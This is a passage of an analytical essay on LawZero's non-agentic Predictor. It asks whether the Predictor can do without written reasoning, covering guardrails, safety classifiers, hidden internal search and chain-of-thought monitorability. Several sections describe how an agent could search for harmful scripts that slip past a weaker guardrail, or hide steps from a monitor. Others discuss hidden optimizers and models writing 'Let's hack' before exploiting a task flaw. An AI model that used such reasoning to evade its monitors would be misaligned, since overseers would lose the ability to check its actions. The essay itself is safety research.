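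It isn't clear that the later rate will last. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so the delayed improvements arrived all at once. OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in computing, and says AI doing the research made a smaller contribution. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

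A Predictor built on one of the newer networks would give better answers in a single pass, but its loss probably overstates how well it would do on hard questions. When the network predicts the next line of a function, it can use the earlier lines, in which the programmer has already done the intermediate work. A user who asks whether a conjecture is true hasn't done any of that work for the network.

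### Does the gap shrink?

Reasoning models also benefit from better pretraining, so a lower pretraining loss doesn't necessarily bring a single-pass predictor closer to them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to OpenAI, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) notes that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, his figures include four OpenAI models, which he rated on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

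| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Trained to reason at length before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

Better pretraining raised GPT-4.5's score 10 points above GPT-4o's, while training to reason added 15 to 22 points with practically no change in the loss. These models also differ in other ways, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 can still write out steps in their answers, so the table doesn't isolate what a model can do in a single pass. But it suggests that in 2024 and 2025 reasoning raised scores more than better pretraining did.

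The research group Epoch AI, which maintains the public version of the index, found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI cautions that developers began to use more computation per answer, more reinforcement learning and written reasoning at about the same time, so it is hard to say which caused the faster rise.

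A better single pass can make a chain of thought more valuable because gains in accuracy compound across steps. Suppose one network gets each step of a problem right 90% of the time, and a better one 99% of the time. On a one-step question, the improvement is 9 points. On a 50-step problem where every step has to be right, the chance of success rises from 0.9⁵⁰, about half a percent, to 0.99⁵⁰, about 60%. This fits OpenAI's account that GPT-4's lower loss made it good at using a chain of thought, which led the company to develop reasoning models.

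The fall in loss since February 2026 may have changed the balance between training and thinking time. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the capability indices show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. If the newest models gain less from each extra token than older ones did, their single-pass performance may be catching up with their step-by-step performance, but METR presents this only as a hypothesis.

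On a fixed set of questions, answering in a single pass should eventually catch up with step-by-step reasoning, because accuracy can't rise above 100%. This may soon happen on grade-school arithmetic, if it hasn't already. But a better network can also solve harder problems when it reasons at length, and on those problems a single pass again starts far behind.

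## Which uses of a non-agentic predictor need long reasoning?

Being far behind on the hardest problems matters only if people want to ask a predictor about them. Bengio plans to offer the Predictor first as a guardrail for existing AI agents. LawZero also expects researchers to use it to generate hypotheses and reason about probabilities, which could include forecasting events, choosing experiments and assessing conjectures. Later, Bengio hopes to build a safer kind of agent from the Predictor's answers. These uses differ a lot in how many of their steps depend on an earlier result.

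### Judging an agent's action

Suppose a coding agent wants to run a script on a company's server. The guardrail asks the Predictor how likely customer records are to leak if the script runs, and how likely they are to leak if it doesn't. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues compare two such answers by their log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_{\text{run}}}{1-p_{\text{run}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{hold}}}{1-p_{\text{hold}}}.$$

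The guardrail blocks the script if Δ reaches a set threshold. If the probability of a leak is 0.02 with the script and 0.01 without it, Δ is about 0.70, so running the script roughly doubles the odds of a leak. The rule was defined for releasing a prediction, but it also applies to an agent's action if the agent has something safe to do instead. The network can estimate the two probabilities in parallel because neither depends on the other. Only working out what the script does could require serial steps.

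In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that a guardrail doesn't need as much computation because "it's more specialised to predicting harm". This is plausible when the harm is easy to recognise, as in a request for bomb-making instructions. But specialisation reduces how much a network has to know, not how many steps it has to follow in a program. For example, a script might spend 200 lines shuffling the names of five folders, like the five cups, and then delete one of them. The guardrail has to work out the final order to tell whether the script deletes temporary files or the customer database. Judging such a script could even be harder than writing it, because the agent may have chosen the shuffles to produce a result it already knew.

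Few scripts are this hard to judge, and judging a script is often easier than writing one. An agent may try dozens of designs before one works, while the guardrail only has to read the script the agent submits. The difficult scripts still matter because an agent might look for them. If a guardrail misjudges one harmful script in 1,000, an agent that can tell which scripts will pass and tries 1,000 unrelated harmful ones has about a 63% chance of finding one that passes.

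Bengio accepts that an agent could defeat a less capable monitor. He proposes having the guardrail reject questions it can't answer reliably, and eventually training the agent and the guardrail together. He also agreed with Wiblin's estimate that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing cost. So specialisation seems more likely to reduce that cost when the guardrail screens for familiar harms than when a capable agent is trying to get past it.

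Long plans add a difficulty that requires memory more than serial reasoning. An agent might copy a table, compress it, open a connection and send the file, and each action could look harmless on its own. A scaffold can put the earlier actions into the context so the predictor can read them all in a single pass. The scaffold also has to keep track of small risks. If each of 100 actions raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.05 and the increases add up, the odds rise by a factor of about 148, but a limit of 0.1 per action would allow every action. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases, which ordinary code can do.

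### Fast and slow safety classifiers

Developers use models that label a user's request or a chatbot's reply as harmful or harmless. Some answer immediately, while others write a chain of thought first. Researchers usually compare them by F1 score, which combines recall (the share of harmful items the model flags) with precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and has a maximum of 100.

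*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) trained the same small Llama model twice on the same 127,465 examples, once with written reasoning and once with only the labels. The F1 scores were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. A different kind of model with about a third as many parameters scored 82.90 in a single pass, using roughly a hundredth of the computation a reasoning classifier needs. The reasoning seemed to justify verdicts more than produce them, since the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs when Na sampled the reasoning again.

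Reasoning helped a little more in a test by NVIDIA. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found F1 scores of 84.1 with reasoning and 83.2 without on standard tests. On safety policies the models had not seen in training, the scores were 87.8 with reasoning and 84.5 without. Nearly all of that gain came from one set of policies, which can contradict the usual rules, for instance by allowing slurs in a game. A model has to apply such a policy to each case rather than rely on what it has learned to recognise.

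Short explanations were enough to get much of the benefit. Training on one-sentence explanations, about 15 tokens instead of 300, gave the same 84.1 on standard tests and 85.4 on the unfamiliar policies. Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model on a mix of examples with and without reasoning. When it answered immediately, it scored 84.7 on standard tests and 85.5 on the unfamiliar policies, so some of what it learned from written reasoning carried over to those answers.

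Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) disagree with Na, arguing in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* that reasoning classifiers are significantly better. Their model beats Llama Guard 3, which classifies without reasoning, by 8.24 points, but the two models also differ in other ways. Na's comparison is better evidence because it changes only the reasoning.

Sai and colleagues' model reasons in its internal numbers instead of in words. It matches the F1 score of GuardReasoner, a classifier that writes out its reasoning, and runs 12.9 times as fast. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a delay of about 57 milliseconds for an 8-billion-parameter model of this type. The model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) is 133 times as fast as its teacher model, which writes out its reasoning, when it processes one item at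 a time and gives only a verdict. With batches of 50 items, it is about 23 times as fast. A narrow ban on self-conditioning would allow these designs, but the strict ban would not.

Written reasoning can make a guardrail miss more harmful requests when it must flag very few harmless ones, a weakness that F1 scores can hide. A company that screens millions of requests needs to avoid blocking many harmless ones, so it may set the threshold to flag at most 1% of them. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested a fine-tuned Llama model at that setting. It caught 40.0% of harmful items when it answered at once and only 13.8% when it reasoned first, although reasoning improved its overall accuracy.

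The cause was overconfidence. As the model reasoned, its probabilities moved towards 0 or 1 even when it was wrong, as one would expect from a loop that uses its own guesses as evidence. A similar model initially gave one harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe and ended at 99%. Once many mistakes have probabilities near 99%, no threshold can separate them from the correct verdicts.

The effect doesn't hold in every case. On CovidQA, where the task is to check whether an answer agrees with a source document, reasoning raised another model's recall at the 1% setting from 26.6% to 70.6%. Averaging the scores from immediate and reasoned answers raised recall further, to 79.2%. Averaging over several chains of reasoning, as the Scientist AI design does, might help in a similar way.

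These tests mostly concern short pieces of text. A guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, would have a similar task, although harm to a user can build up over many turns that each look safe. Judging a long program is quite different. Na expects reasoning to help with multi-step policies, rules that build on one another and cases that require looking something up, but didn't test any of these.

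### The price of blocking when unsure

If a guardrail can't work out what a script does, it can block the script. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed rejecting any action that is too likely to violate at least one plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and passing ambiguous cases to a person. This keeps the system safe, but less useful work gets done.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 unfamiliar scripts are harmful and that the guardrail blocks any script with at least a 1% chance of harm. A single pass that can't tell the scripts apart gives each one a 2% chance. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, but the guardrail blocks all 1,000 scripts, including 980 harmless ones. A slower check might clear 900 scripts, one of them harmful, and leave 100, of which 19 are harmful. The guardrail would then block only 81 harmless scripts but let one harmful script through.

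But a vague answer can also let harmful scripts through. If fewer than 1% of the scripts were harmful, the guardrail would let them all run. Under the log-odds rule, a predictor that can't work out what a script does may give the same probability of a leak whether or not the script runs, which makes Δ zero and lets the script through. The guardrail can therefore block uncertain cases only if it can detect the uncertainty, so Bengio's plan to estimate the reliability of each answer is essential if the Predictor has to answer in one pass.

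Real classifiers also flag many harmless items when they are set to catch most harmful ones. When it reasoned first, Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned model caught 76.9% of harmful items at its normal setting, but it also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones, or 1,530 in every 10,000. At the strict setting, it flagged 100 in every 10,000 harmless items but caught only 13.8% of the harmful ones.

In some situations, blocking an action is unsafe. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a guardrail might be asked whether steering left will keep a vehicle from hitting a child. Blocking the turn could cause the collision, and so could a slow answer. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 0.8 metres in 57 milliseconds and 8 metres in 570 milliseconds. A ban on long reasoning would make little difference here, because there is no time for it anyway.

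### Forecasting events

A typical forecasting question is whether a new policy will reduce a country's carbon emissions within five years. A forecaster can start from how often similar policies have worked, then adjust for factors such as the state of the economy and the strength of enforcement. If the pieces of evidence are independent, each multiplies the odds by some factor, and the order doesn't matter. For example, if the starting probability is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, three pieces of evidence that each double the odds raise them to 8 to 4, a probability of about 0.67. A network can evaluate all three at once. The small gains from written reasoning in most forecasting tests are consistent with this.

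Some forecasts involve dependent steps. Predicting a negotiation may require working out how one side will respond to an offer, then how the other will respond to that. A forecast can also change the event it describes. Suppose the probability of a bank run is 0.1 + 0.5q if the system publishes a forecast of q. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 0.2. In the 2026 design, the scaffold looks for such a value. It could do this without a chain of thought by asking the Predictor, in parallel, how likely the event would be if each percentage from 0 to 100 were published, then choosing a percentage that matches the Predictor's answer.

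A vague forecast is often useful because the outcome itself may be uncertain. An insurer can price policies using a calibrated 2% chance of flooding without knowing which houses will flood, though more detail would help it charge each household more fairly.

### Judging a hypothesis

Scientific questions vary more than forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues mention two that show the range: whether a drug will treat a lung disease and whether a spacecraft will reach orbit.

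The Predictor might consider whether the drug reaches the lungs, binds to its target, reduces inflammation and improves breathing. There are only four steps, each depending on the one before, and earlier trials provide direct evidence about the final result. A computer simulating the spacecraft's ascent has to calculate each position and velocity from the previous ones, which takes 6,000 steps for ten minutes at ten updates per second. The Predictor could still give a reasonable estimate in a single pass, based on similar rockets, but it might miss a design error that only shows up in the simulation.

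A rough answer can be valuable if it directs researchers to better candidates. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 compounds work and a laboratory can test 50. If it chooses at random, it will find 0.5 working compounds on average. If a predictor can only narrow the choice to 100 compounds that include 5 of the 10, testing 50 of those at random will find 2.5 on average. The laboratory would make five times as many discoveries, even though the predictor would be right to give each compound in the group only a 5% chance of working.

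### Choosing an experiment

An informative experiment is one whose result is likely to change how probable the competing theories are. Write T for a theory, e for an experiment and o for an outcome. The expected information gain, measured in bits, is

$$\text{EIG}(e) = \sum_T \sum_o P(T)\,P(o \mid T, e)\,\log_2 \frac{P(o \mid T, e)}{P(o \mid e)},$$

where $P(o \mid e)$ is the average of $P(o \mid T, e)$ over the theories, weighted by $P(T)$. An outcome counts for more if some theories predict it much more strongly than others do.

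Suppose a biologist has three theories about why a bacterium survives an antibiotic. The biologist could block its pumps and see whether it dies, or check whether the drug disappears from the dish.

| Theory | Probability | Bacteria die when pumps are blocked | Drug disappears from the dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cell pumps the drug out | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| An enzyme destroys the drug | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
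| The drug's target has changed | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The bacteria have an overall 0.5 chance of dying if the biologist blocks their pumps, and that experiment has an expected information gain of 0.53 bits. The drug has a 0.3 chance of disappearing from the dish, and checking whether it has disappeared has an expected gain of 0.41 bits. The biologist should block the pumps first because that experiment has the higher expected gain.

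This takes nine calls to the Predictor, one for each probability in the table. No call depends on another, so the network can process them together and ordinary code can do the arithmetic. In general, K theories and M experiments, each with R possible outcomes, take K + KM(R − 1) calls. With 20 theories and 1,000 experiments that each have 10 possible outcomes, that is 180,020 calls. This is a lot of computation, but the calls don't have to run one after another.

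The code can also plan ahead. If the bacteria survive with their pumps blocked, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the pump theory to 0.1, and checking the dish next would gain 0.53 bits. If they die, checking the dish would gain only 0.12 bits. The code can calculate this without new calls to the predictor, provided that the two results are independent once the theory is known.

Nobody can list every possible experiment, so in 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed training one network to suggest experiments and another to estimate their information gain. Each training example uses a theory and an outcome drawn at random with the probabilities the Scientist AI assigns them, and records the logarithm in the formula. For the pump experiment, nine draws in ten give 0.85 and the tenth gives −2.32, for an average of 0.53. The estimator learns to predict that average, so a researcher can later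 get an estimate for a new experiment without the calls to the Scientist AI.

Vague answers may be good enough for choosing between experiments. If the Predictor gave 0.6 and 0.4 wherever the table has 0.9 and 0.1, the expected gains would fall to 0.029 and 0.022 bits, but blocking the pumps would still rank first. Thinking of the theories and predicting what each implies is harder. When a theory's prediction requires a long calculation, choosing an experiment needs as much serial reasoning as judging a hypothesis.

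### Conjectures and proofs

A mathematician might ask the predictor how likely it is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The predictor can give a high probability in a single pass, because larger even numbers tend to be the sum of two primes in more ways. This estimate could help the mathematician decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, but finding either may still take a very long series of steps in which each result suggests the next.

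Checking a detailed proof needs much less serial reasoning than finding one. The Predictor can judge whether line 40 follows from lines 12 and 31 before it has judged those lines, so it can check all the lines in parallel. But it has to be extremely accurate, because small doubts about each line add up. To give a 100-line proof a 0.99 probability of being correct, it needs to give each line about 0.9999, so vague answers are of little use. A line that skips a difficult argument can also require long reasoning to check.

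### Supplying probabilities for a policy

Bengio would build a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by having the Predictor estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. For a travel assistant, the Predictor might estimate how likely the user is to arrive by noon, with nobody harmed, if the assistant buys a certain train ticket now. The assistant can get estimates for all the available tickets side by side and choose the best. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues reached grandmaster level by rating moves in this way.

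The answer also depends on what the assistant will do later, such as whether it will notice a delay and book a taxi. With 10 options at each of 10 stages, there are 10 billion possible plans. A program can avoid examining them all by following the promising ones and dropping the rest, but each choice of which to follow then depends on earlier results. Without such a search, the network has to estimate in one pass how the rest of the plan will go.

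A calibrated predictor that gives every action the same probability doesn't help a policy choose between them. Small errors also matter more here than in most other uses, because the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose 100 actions each have a 0.5 chance of success and the estimates are typically off by 0.1 in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 0.75 on average, although that action is no better than the others. Similarly, a policy that picks actions with low estimates of harm will tend to pick ones whose harm the Predictor underestimates. Bengio expects the agentic version to need about as much computation and as large a network as the leading models.

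### Ranking the uses

| Use, from most to least serial reasoning | Is a calibrated but vague answer useful? | Basis for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Settling a conjecture that has no written proof | Only for deciding what to work on | Evidence, from large gains in mathematics tests |
| Judging a long or deliberately obscure program | Only if the guardrail can tell that it is unsure, and then it blocks much harmless work | Argument |
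| Choosing actions in a long task | Only if it ranks the actions correctly | Evidence in board games, argument elsewhere |
| Judging a scientific hypothesis | Yes, for choosing which candidates to test | Some evidence from graduate-level questions, argument for open research |
| Choosing from a list of experiments | Yes, if it ranks the experiments correctly | Argument |
| Checking a detailed proof | Rarely, because small doubts add up | Argument |
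| Forecasting events | Yes | Evidence, from small gains in most forecasting tests |
| Labelling short messages as harmful | Yes, if it separates most harmful messages from harmless ones | Evidence, from models trained with and without reasoning |

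## Would a ban push the search for answers inside the network?

Settling a conjecture, tracing an obscure program and choosing actions in a long task all involve search, which means trying candidates and keeping the ones that work. A reasoning model can do this in text. If a developer forbids the text but keeps training the network for accuracy, training may favour weights that search inside the hidden layers, where nobody can read the steps. A ban meant to prevent goal-directed behaviour could then encourage a form of it that is harder to see.

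A ban can push the search for answers inside the network only if it applies during training. If a developer trains a model with written steps and forbids them only in use, the weights don't change, so the ban lowers accuracy without adding pressure to search internally. That pressure is probably greatest with training methods like that of Deng and colleagues, which gradually removes the written steps.

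### Why training might favour a searcher

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training will produce a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything.

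Their simple model treats training as a fixed budget of effort, P. The task comes in N kinds of situation, each needing a different response. Training can use f(x) of the budget to build an internal searcher that contributes x in every situation, and it has to divide the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose a budget of 1,000 units is divided equally among the kinds of situation a network faces, and building a searcher uses 200 units but adds 10 to each kind. With 10 kinds, each gets 100 units without the searcher and 90 with it, so ready-made rules are better. With 1,000 kinds, each gets 1 unit without the searcher and 10.8 with it. A predictor for science and mathematics faces a great many kinds of question, so by this model internal search would probably be better there. Hubinger and colleagues add that predicting people may require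 some machinery for reasoning about goals, which the network could reuse for a search of its own.

The same paper also gives reasons to expect less internal search under a strict ban. When running time is limited, training tends to favor networks that have already learned useful rules, which leaves less to search for at run time. Storing intermediate results, as a chain of thought does, has the opposite effect because it gives a search more time. A strict ban could therefore push search inside the network by removing the readable place to do it, but it also removes much of the time any search would need. Which effect is larger depends on how much searching a network can do in a single pass.

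### Look-ahead in a chess network

At least one strong network looks ahead in a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) stud­ies the network that suggests moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, with the engine's external search turned off. The network has 15 layers and handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a token.

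To find positions where look-ahead should matter, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of these puzzles, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. The network only has to output the knight move, so information about the rook's move should affect the output only if the network looks ahead.

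The main test was activation patching, which replaces a small part of a network's internal activity with the activity from a slightly altered position and measures how much the output changes. When Jenner and colleagues patched the activity for the square where the third move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell by an average equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the first move's square and the altered square, had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity, to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes applied to an untrained copy of the network.

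They didn't test whether Leela compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies a lot with the position. But look-ahead doesn't always decide the answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and attributes the failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead.

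### Planned routes and planned rhymes

Researchers have found much longer plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can make the level unsolvable with one bad push. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to read which way the network would later push a box from each square. The planned routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time.

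To check that the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues altered its internal activity to discourage it from taking the short route to the boxes. It then took a longer route in 90–99% of the test levels, depending on the layer they altered. Random alterations of similar size had this effect in about 30% of the levels.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted box movements in a network of the same design up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) identified weights that extend a route from one square to the next.

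Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller example in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they describe in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". The model's internal activity represented "rabbit" before it wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

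| Network | Training | Does it feed its own state or output back in? | What it represents in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's move network | Copying the results of an earlier model's search | No | Moves in a chess puzzle |
| Main Sokoban network | Reinforcement learning | Yes, its internal state | Routes for the boxes |
| Feed-forward Sokoban network | Reinforcement learning | No | Routes for the boxes |
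| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Predicting text, then further training that included reinforcement learning | Yes, its written tokens | The rhyme at the end of a line |

Leela's network is the closest of these to a single-pass predictor trained on fixed data. But its training data consisted of the results of searches, so looking ahead directly helped the network match them. A Predictor trained on the conclusions of long reasoning chains would benefit from internal search in a similar way. It is less clear that training on measurements and records of what people said would reward internal search so strongly.

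### How far could a hidden search go?

Board games also show the limits of training pressure. AlphaGo Zero's network was trained to match the results of search, but it remained far weaker in a single pass than with search. The number of layers limits a hidden search as it does any long calculation, although the network can follow several short lines of search in parallel. If a developer imposes a strict ban and keeps the usual number of layers, the network will most likely fail on the hardest questions rather than solve them with a powerful hidden search.

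The main Sokoban network has more room to search, because it runs its three layers three times per move and carries its internal state over to the next move. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues raised its success rate by 4.7% by giving it six extra steps to compute before it acted. The network had also learned in training to gain time by itself. It sometimes walked in circles before making a move it couldn't undo, and its planned routes changed 60% faster while it circled. A stateless predictor limited to one pass has no equivalent way to gain computing time.

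The risk of a hidden search grows if the developer tries to recover the lost accuracy by adding layers or running the existing ones in a loop. Either change gives the network more steps in which to search but produces no text for people to read. Neither ban limits the number of layers, and the narrower ban also permits loops.

### What would the network be searching for?

A network that tests one prime after another until it finds one that divides 8,633 is searching, but its objective concerns only arithmetic. A predictor might also search for the best explanation of a patient's symptoms, or for a chess player's next move, in which case the goal of winning belongs to the player. In the dangerous kind of search, the predictor would look through its own possible answers for one whose effects on the world it prefers. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search tends to come with coherent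 objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

A network can also have a plan without comparing it with alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found no sign that the Sokoban network assigns values to competing plans and picks the best, though they have low confidence in this negative result. Bush and colleagues interpret similar evidence as showing a form of search, because the network seems to drop routes that turn out to be blocked.

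A time limit may also distort what a network searches for. If the true objective takes a long time to evaluate, training may favour a network that searches using a substitute that is faster to evaluate. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which gave people a desire for food and company and an aversion to pain, so they don't have to calculate how an injury will affect their number of descendants. A predictor with too little time might similarly favour claims that resemble textbook statements over claims that fit the evidence. It would then make systematic mistakes about unusual hypotheses, which would be bad for science but very different from scheming.

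### LawZero's argument that dangerous predictors are rare

LawZero doesn't try to rule out internal search. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor capable of serious harm, whether the harmful errors would come from a hidden optimizer or from ordinary inaccuracy. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind a guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. They then sort all possible Predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. The bound they prove, which holds at every step of training, is

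$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that R and C are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues have arguments for this but no proof.

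Bengio and colleagues' example for R is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, the guardrail would have to wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this figure only for a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

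Independence is a poor assumption for a hidden optimizer's mistakes, because a single mechanism could produce them all. If one in a million Predictors in some band had such a mechanism, R would be at least one in a million, no matter how many mistakes the harm required.

An appendix gives a geometric argument that doesn't assume the mistakes are independent. It represents a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension per query. Suppose there are a million queries, 10,000 of which are critical to the harm, and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. On average, 1% of the squared error will fall on the critical queries. By the appendix's formula, the chance that this share reaches 2% is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹. But a real network uses the same weights for many queries, so its errors aren't equally likely to point in every direction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that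 the argument weakens if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes.

The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariance, which means training doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors, though it could still favour some other trait that happens to accompany danger. Internal search could also make R larger. If a ban meant that only networks with an internal search could reach a low loss, most Predictors in the low-loss bands would be searchers, and R would depend on how many searchers are dangerous. No experiment has measured this. Bengio and colleagues note that testers could refute a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but that failing to find them wouldn't prove R is small.

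A strict ban would also weaken other parts of LawZero's case. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous hidden optimizer would either reveal itself in the intermediate statements the Explainer proposes, which people can audit, or have to keep making coordinated errors. A single pass produces no intermediate statements. Their fallback argument, which doesn't depend on R or C, is that with enough computation the Predictor approaches the posterior, and is then safe as long as the posterior would be safe behind the same guardrail. But on questions that need more sequential steps than the layers can provide, a Predictor limited to one pass may never get close to the posterior, however long it is trained.

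### The value of readable reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written reasoning gives developers an unusual chance to oversee AI systems. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. People can usually understand that text because the model learned to write from human language, and an automatic monitor can flag suspicious passages. Models that were about to exploit a flaw in their task have written things like "Let's hack".

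The longest stretch of unreadable computation is about as long in a single pass as in a chain of thought from the same network, because the chain only adds more such stretches with readable text between them. A strict ban therefore prevents the network from drifting as it reads its own samples, but it doesn't make any single pass easier to inspect, and it removes the text a monitor would have read.

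Korbak and colleagues warn that some harmful actions need little reasoning, so harmless-looking text is weak evidence that a model is safe. The text may also leave out part of the relevant reasoning, as in the forecasting experiment with altered inputs.

In the November 2025 talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak suggested that researchers overstate this problem by testing models on tasks the models could do without writing anything. Korbak cited research by METR and Google DeepMind suggesting that written reasoning becomes more faithful as tasks get harder. If that is right, written reasoning is most informative on the questions that models are worst at answering in a single pass.

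Probes can't yet replace readable text. The chess and Sokoban researchers knew where to look, because each square of the board has its own place in the network, and they could compare what they found with known moves. A question about a lung disease has no comparable layout, and nobody has a list of the internal steps a good answer should involve.

Readable reasoning may not last either. Korbak and colleagues expect that further reinforcement learning could move the text away from ordinary English, and that rewarding text for looking harmless could make it a worse record of how the model reached its answer. In the talk, Korbak said the most worrying threat is probably a shift to designs that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers. A developer who bans chains of thought and then adds hidden depth to recover the lost accuracy would be making that shift. If a strict ban is meant for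 safety, the developer should probably also limit the network's depth and accept that the network will leave some hard questions unanswered.

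## Can people or automatic checkers direct the steps instead?

A developer can keep the network shallow and still use it for long reasoning by moving the steps outside the network. In decomposition, a person or a scaffold splits the question into parts, the predictor answers each part in a fresh context, and a fixed rule combines the answers. The 24 divisions for 8,633 worked this way. Only the narrower ban allows this, and only if the network's guesses don't enter later questions as facts. That condition is hard to meet unless the parts are independent.

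### From teams of people to copies of a model

Factored cognition is the idea that a group can do difficult intellectual work even if each member sees only a small piece of it. Iterated amplification, a training method introduced in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), is based on a similar idea. For example, someone judging a city's transit plan might ask several copies of a model about costs, risks and the groups the plan would serve badly, then combine their answers. Training teaches the model to give the combined answer directly. The improved model answers the subquestions in the next round, so it can gradually take on harder questions.

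Christiano and colleagues ran experiments on five artificial tasks. In one, a table assigns each of 64 positions a next position, and the question is where a counter will be after, say, 40 moves. A splitting rule breaks this into two questions, where the counter will be after 20 moves and where a counter starting from there will be after 20 more. The network learned the task nearly as quickly as one trained on correct answers, although nobody gave it the answers to the long questions. Training used the splitting rule about 7,000 times, whereas ordinary training on such tasks took tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did all the splitting, and they acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real questions.

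The research organisation Ought (2020) tested splitting the evaluation of an argument among people. An expert read a whole film review, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step of the argument, and a fixed rule accepted the claim only if every step seemed valid. On 49 arguments with about four steps each, the best settings of the rule gave 69% accuracy, compared with 55% when judges saw only the claim. Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and another reasonable choice gave 55%.

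Some of the mistakes occurred because short quotations left out necessary evidence. One review called a film's activists "kids" and "brats", and an expert falsely claimed they were in high school. Details scattered through the review ruled this out, but no short quotation contained enough of them to convince a judge.

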